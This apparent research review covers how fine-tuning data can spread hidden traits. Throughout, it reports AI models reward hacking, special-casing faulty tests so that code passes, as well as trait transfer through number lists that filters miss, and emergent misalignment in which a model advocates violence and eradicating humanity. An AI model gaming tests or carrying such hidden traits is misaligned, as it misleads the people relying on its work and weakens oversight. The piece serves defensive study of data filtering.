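In 2025, researchers tried to make a model cheat by training it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with the tests that each solution should pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by adding a special case, which counted as a hack. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this took a special case. With that prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.

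The researchers then built a training set with no hacks. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones with the help of a judge model, and removed any hacks that remained. They also read many of the answers by hand and removed two or three more hacks they found. This left 146 examples.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with and without the original system prompt, then tested both versions on new problems of the same kind. The version trained with the prompt hacked less than before fine-tuning, while the one trained without it hacked significantly more, even though the training answers were the same.

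The model hacked nearly as much as one trained entirely on hacks. This comparison is limited because the other model was trained with the hacking prompt in place, so it could have learned to hack mainly when told to.

### What carried the habit over

The most direct explanation is the reasoning before each answer. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around a faulty test and then wrote a correct function. Training with the hacking prompt removed teaches the model to reason this way in response to plain requests. Screening in reinforcement learning can similarly strengthen habits that accompany hacks. Most of the reasoning was unremarkable, though. One researcher judged ten randomly chosen examples and found two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.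 Training on the answers alone would be a good test of this explanation, but the researchers didn't do this.

The filter may also have changed the mix of problems, dropping those where the model was likely to cheat and keeping those where it talked about cheating but would gain little from it. Drawing ten answers per problem limited this effect. Even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, ten draws include at least one honest answer about 65% of the time. Both versions also trained on the same problems, and only one hacked more, so the mix can't be the whole cause, though it may have added to the effect of removing the prompt.

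The answers might also carry statistical traces of the hacking prompt that would affect only another copy of GPT-4o-mini. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it, so traces specific to GPT-4o-mini can't explain the whole effect, though they may explain why it was strongest in that model.

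Reasoning has the best support of the three, but the support is indirect and comes from one kind of coding task. A filter should probably score the reasoning as well as the answer, using trusted examples produced under a neutral prompt, though this is untested here. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. In reinforcement learning, rollouts could again shift towards hacks that the filter misses, in this case because they don't appear in the reasoning.

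### Traits that travel in unrelated data

Statistical traces can carry a trait by themselves. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed badly formatted answers and any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before. A content filter would have nothing to remove from such data. A similarity filter might also miss the trait, because lists of three-digit numbers look much alike.

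Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset. In one of their setups, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves.

A tendency to cheat can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a chess game that a model can win only by hacking it. They steered Qwen3.6-27B's activations until it tried to hack nearly every game, then trained three students on 100,000 number lists from the steered model. The students hacked in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. Each student played only 64 games, but all three hacked in at least half of them.

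Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text. Training on text alone can also pass on a tendency, but it may take far more data. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts. A student trained only on text reached at most 17.0%, using 4.5 million lists.

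### Why a student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the argument.

In a simplified version, training has moved the teacher a little way, to $\theta_0 + \delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of how strongly each parameter affects each output, on whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, its parameters change by

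$$\eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

Multiplying this change by $\delta$, entry by entry, and adding up the results tells us whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so to a first approximation the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If $\delta$ is the change that gave the teacher a preference for owls, even training on number lists can move the student in the direction of $\delta$. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait. Transfer to such a student is still possible, but the guarantee that it won't move away from the teacher no longer holds.

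*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' demonstration with a small network that sorts inputs into ten classes and has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student trained only to copy these extra outputs can still get better at sorting.

The argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, because its parameters never changed. For that case, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that training shifts the student's activations in a similar one. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Their explanation also helps predict which traits will transfer. Adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs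 to the original model didn't make it favour those animals, and the students didn't come to favour them either.

### How much a different base model helps

One precaution is to use a teacher whose base model (the pretrained network that developers fine-tune into an assistant) differs from the student's. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a Qwen student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student built on Nemotron, a model from a different family, scored 9.8% before similar training and 9.5% after.

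Tang and colleagues found that transfer also occurs between different models, though it is weaker. They trained thousands of students, most of them small, on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how often a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much higher its preference was in those runs than a matched control's.

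| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| different size | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| different model family | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

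Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's greatly lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. It helped much less when students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's token probabilities. In that setup, a preference for bears passed between different base models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher with a different base model was more effective than one that shared the student's. Part of this signal was explicit, because the students could learn from the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

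Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but not when they trained all the parameters (full fine-tuning). Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model, so it isn't a dependable safeguard.

Scrambling the data isn't reliable either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier work. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number, 40–92% of the transfer survived in one model family and 5–36% in another.

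A more targeted remedy is to mask the tokens that carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral teachers. Masking such tokens weakens transfer, but developers can find them this way only if they already suspect the trait.

### When the filter selects for the trait

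In their main French experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained only on the half of the number lists that was most characteristic of the teacher, which they selected by comparing how likely each list was under the teacher and under the original model. A filter that keeps the episodes most typical of a trusted model would make a similar selection. If the trusted model has a hidden trait, the filter could favour the episodes that carry it.

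The episodes don't even have to come from the biased model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied a method called Logit-Linear Selection. It starts from real preference data (pairs of better and worse answers to the same request) and keeps the pairs that best agree with a model prompted to have some trait. Training on those pairs can instil the trait. Tang and colleagues cite this work as a case where preferences transferred between model families. Every example can be genuine, because the trait comes from the selection. Developers who let a model choose their training data should therefore examine that model as carefully as one that writes the data.

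### Narrow faults with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is roughly the converse of subliminal learning, because the training examples do contain a fault. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, and Reddy and colleagues have also studied it with such code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested violence to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Yet each training example resembled ordinary code with a security flaw of the kind people often introduce by accident, so a filter with ordinary code as its trusted set might not reject it.

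*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational had this effect. Similar answers can therefore have different effects depending on the request, much as the honest answers from GPT-4o-mini did. A filter should compare the request and answer as a pair with trusted behaviour.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those subjects.

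Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, they express the rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, a rise from 60% to 80% gives a $\Delta$ of 0.5. The average $\Delta$ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on the same prompts with harmless answers caused almost no change. The ranking is less certain because each combination had only one training run. Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general ability, and the LoRA training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

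### Looking for such data before training

Checking the content of training examples helps, but *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that examples that had passed a harm classifier could still weaken refusals. Several 2026 studies instead try to predict how training on a dataset will change a model.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) mixed benign and faulty examples in equal parts, ranked them by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait, and retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones. This substantially reduced the trait in every dataset they tried, including insecure code. A few examples accounted for much of the trait. Training on the whole insecure-code mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the most influential part gave a score roughly ten times as high.

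The fastest method measures how far each example's activations point in the trait's direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for the gradient-based methods, and it needs only the original model. But it sometimes failed completely on mathematics with deliberate mistakes, perhaps because a wrong sum doesn't look evil. The gradient-based methods were more robust, but they need a model that has already trained on the data, as does SafeTulu's gradient test on insecure code.

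*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicts, before any training, whether a dataset will lead to a given fault. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes towards that fault and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it. On new datasets and stronger models, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.801, where 0.5 is guessing. Leading AI models that made the forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

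The researchers then used the forecasts to help a classifier filter 1,000 ordinary conversations. On multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models tested, with one tie. However, the results were mixed when this filtering was compared with randomly removing the same number of examples. When another AI system held long conversations with the trained GPT-4.1 to probe its behaviour, the advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error. The forecasts may help developers decide which datasets to examine more closely, but the evidence for using them to remove individual examples is weak.

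Hu and colleagues approach subliminal data by asking what prompt could have produced it. Suppose a teacher with system prompt $s^*$ wrote the answers. The average loss of the original model under some other prompt $s$ is

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s))\big]$$

where $H$ is the unavoidable uncertainty in the teacher's answers to request $x$. Only the KL term depends on $s$, and it is zero when $s = s^*$, so the prompt that best predicts the data should be the one that generated it.

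SALVE first finds a string of numbers that works like a good prompt, then has the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. It named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while most other methods never did. It also worked when unrelated data diluted the lists, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. But SALVE might miss traits that are hard to express in a prompt. For example, none of the prompts that Dubiński and colleagues tried could reproduce their student's letter counting.

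### Keeping track of where episodes came from

A filter can also use provenance, a record of how each episode was produced. For text written by a model, the record should include the model, its fine-tuning history, its system prompt and the method used to select its answers. Developers could then reject everything written under a prompt that encouraged cheating, even answers that look honest.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in a pool come from GPT-4o-mini under the hacking prompt, and 280 of those are hacks. A perfect content filter removes the 280 and leaves 720 honest answers from the same source, about 7% of the remaining data. A provenance filter removes all 1,000, including the 720 with no visible fault. Developers can easily accept that loss if they can generate more answers under a neutral prompt.

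The evidence for this is indirect. The hacking and subliminal-learning experiments show that the source can matter even when the content looks clean, but none of them compared a provenance filter with a content filter on a mixed pool. Another option is to restore the original prompt. This reduced hacking in GPT-4o-mini, but it could also link the prompt more strongly to bad behaviour, as happened with Clarke and colleagues' labelled hacks.

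Text from the web rarely has provenance records, and a record that correctly names the teacher doesn't help if nobody knows about the teacher's trait. Comparing the base models of teacher and student can also wrongly suggest that the data is safe. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a screen based on shared starting parameters misses signals carried in the structure of the output layer, which models can share even when their starting parameters differ.

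### Testing the trained model

None of these checks is complete, so developers also need to test the model after training, and a single overall score is not enough. Domingues and colleagues compared their eight measures with the eight questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but their $\Delta$ for discrimination was 0.18. Models trained on one set of faulty mathematics also had a rate of zero, but their $\Delta$ for deception was 0.31.

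It may also be possible to inspect the change in the model directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the student's parameter changes, without access to the training data. This could help a company that receives a model that someone else fine-tuned.

Behavioural tests should cover different prompts, including the one used in training. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under its training prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Students that had learned to answer women's names in French never did so for men's names, so a tester who used only men's names would have missed this.
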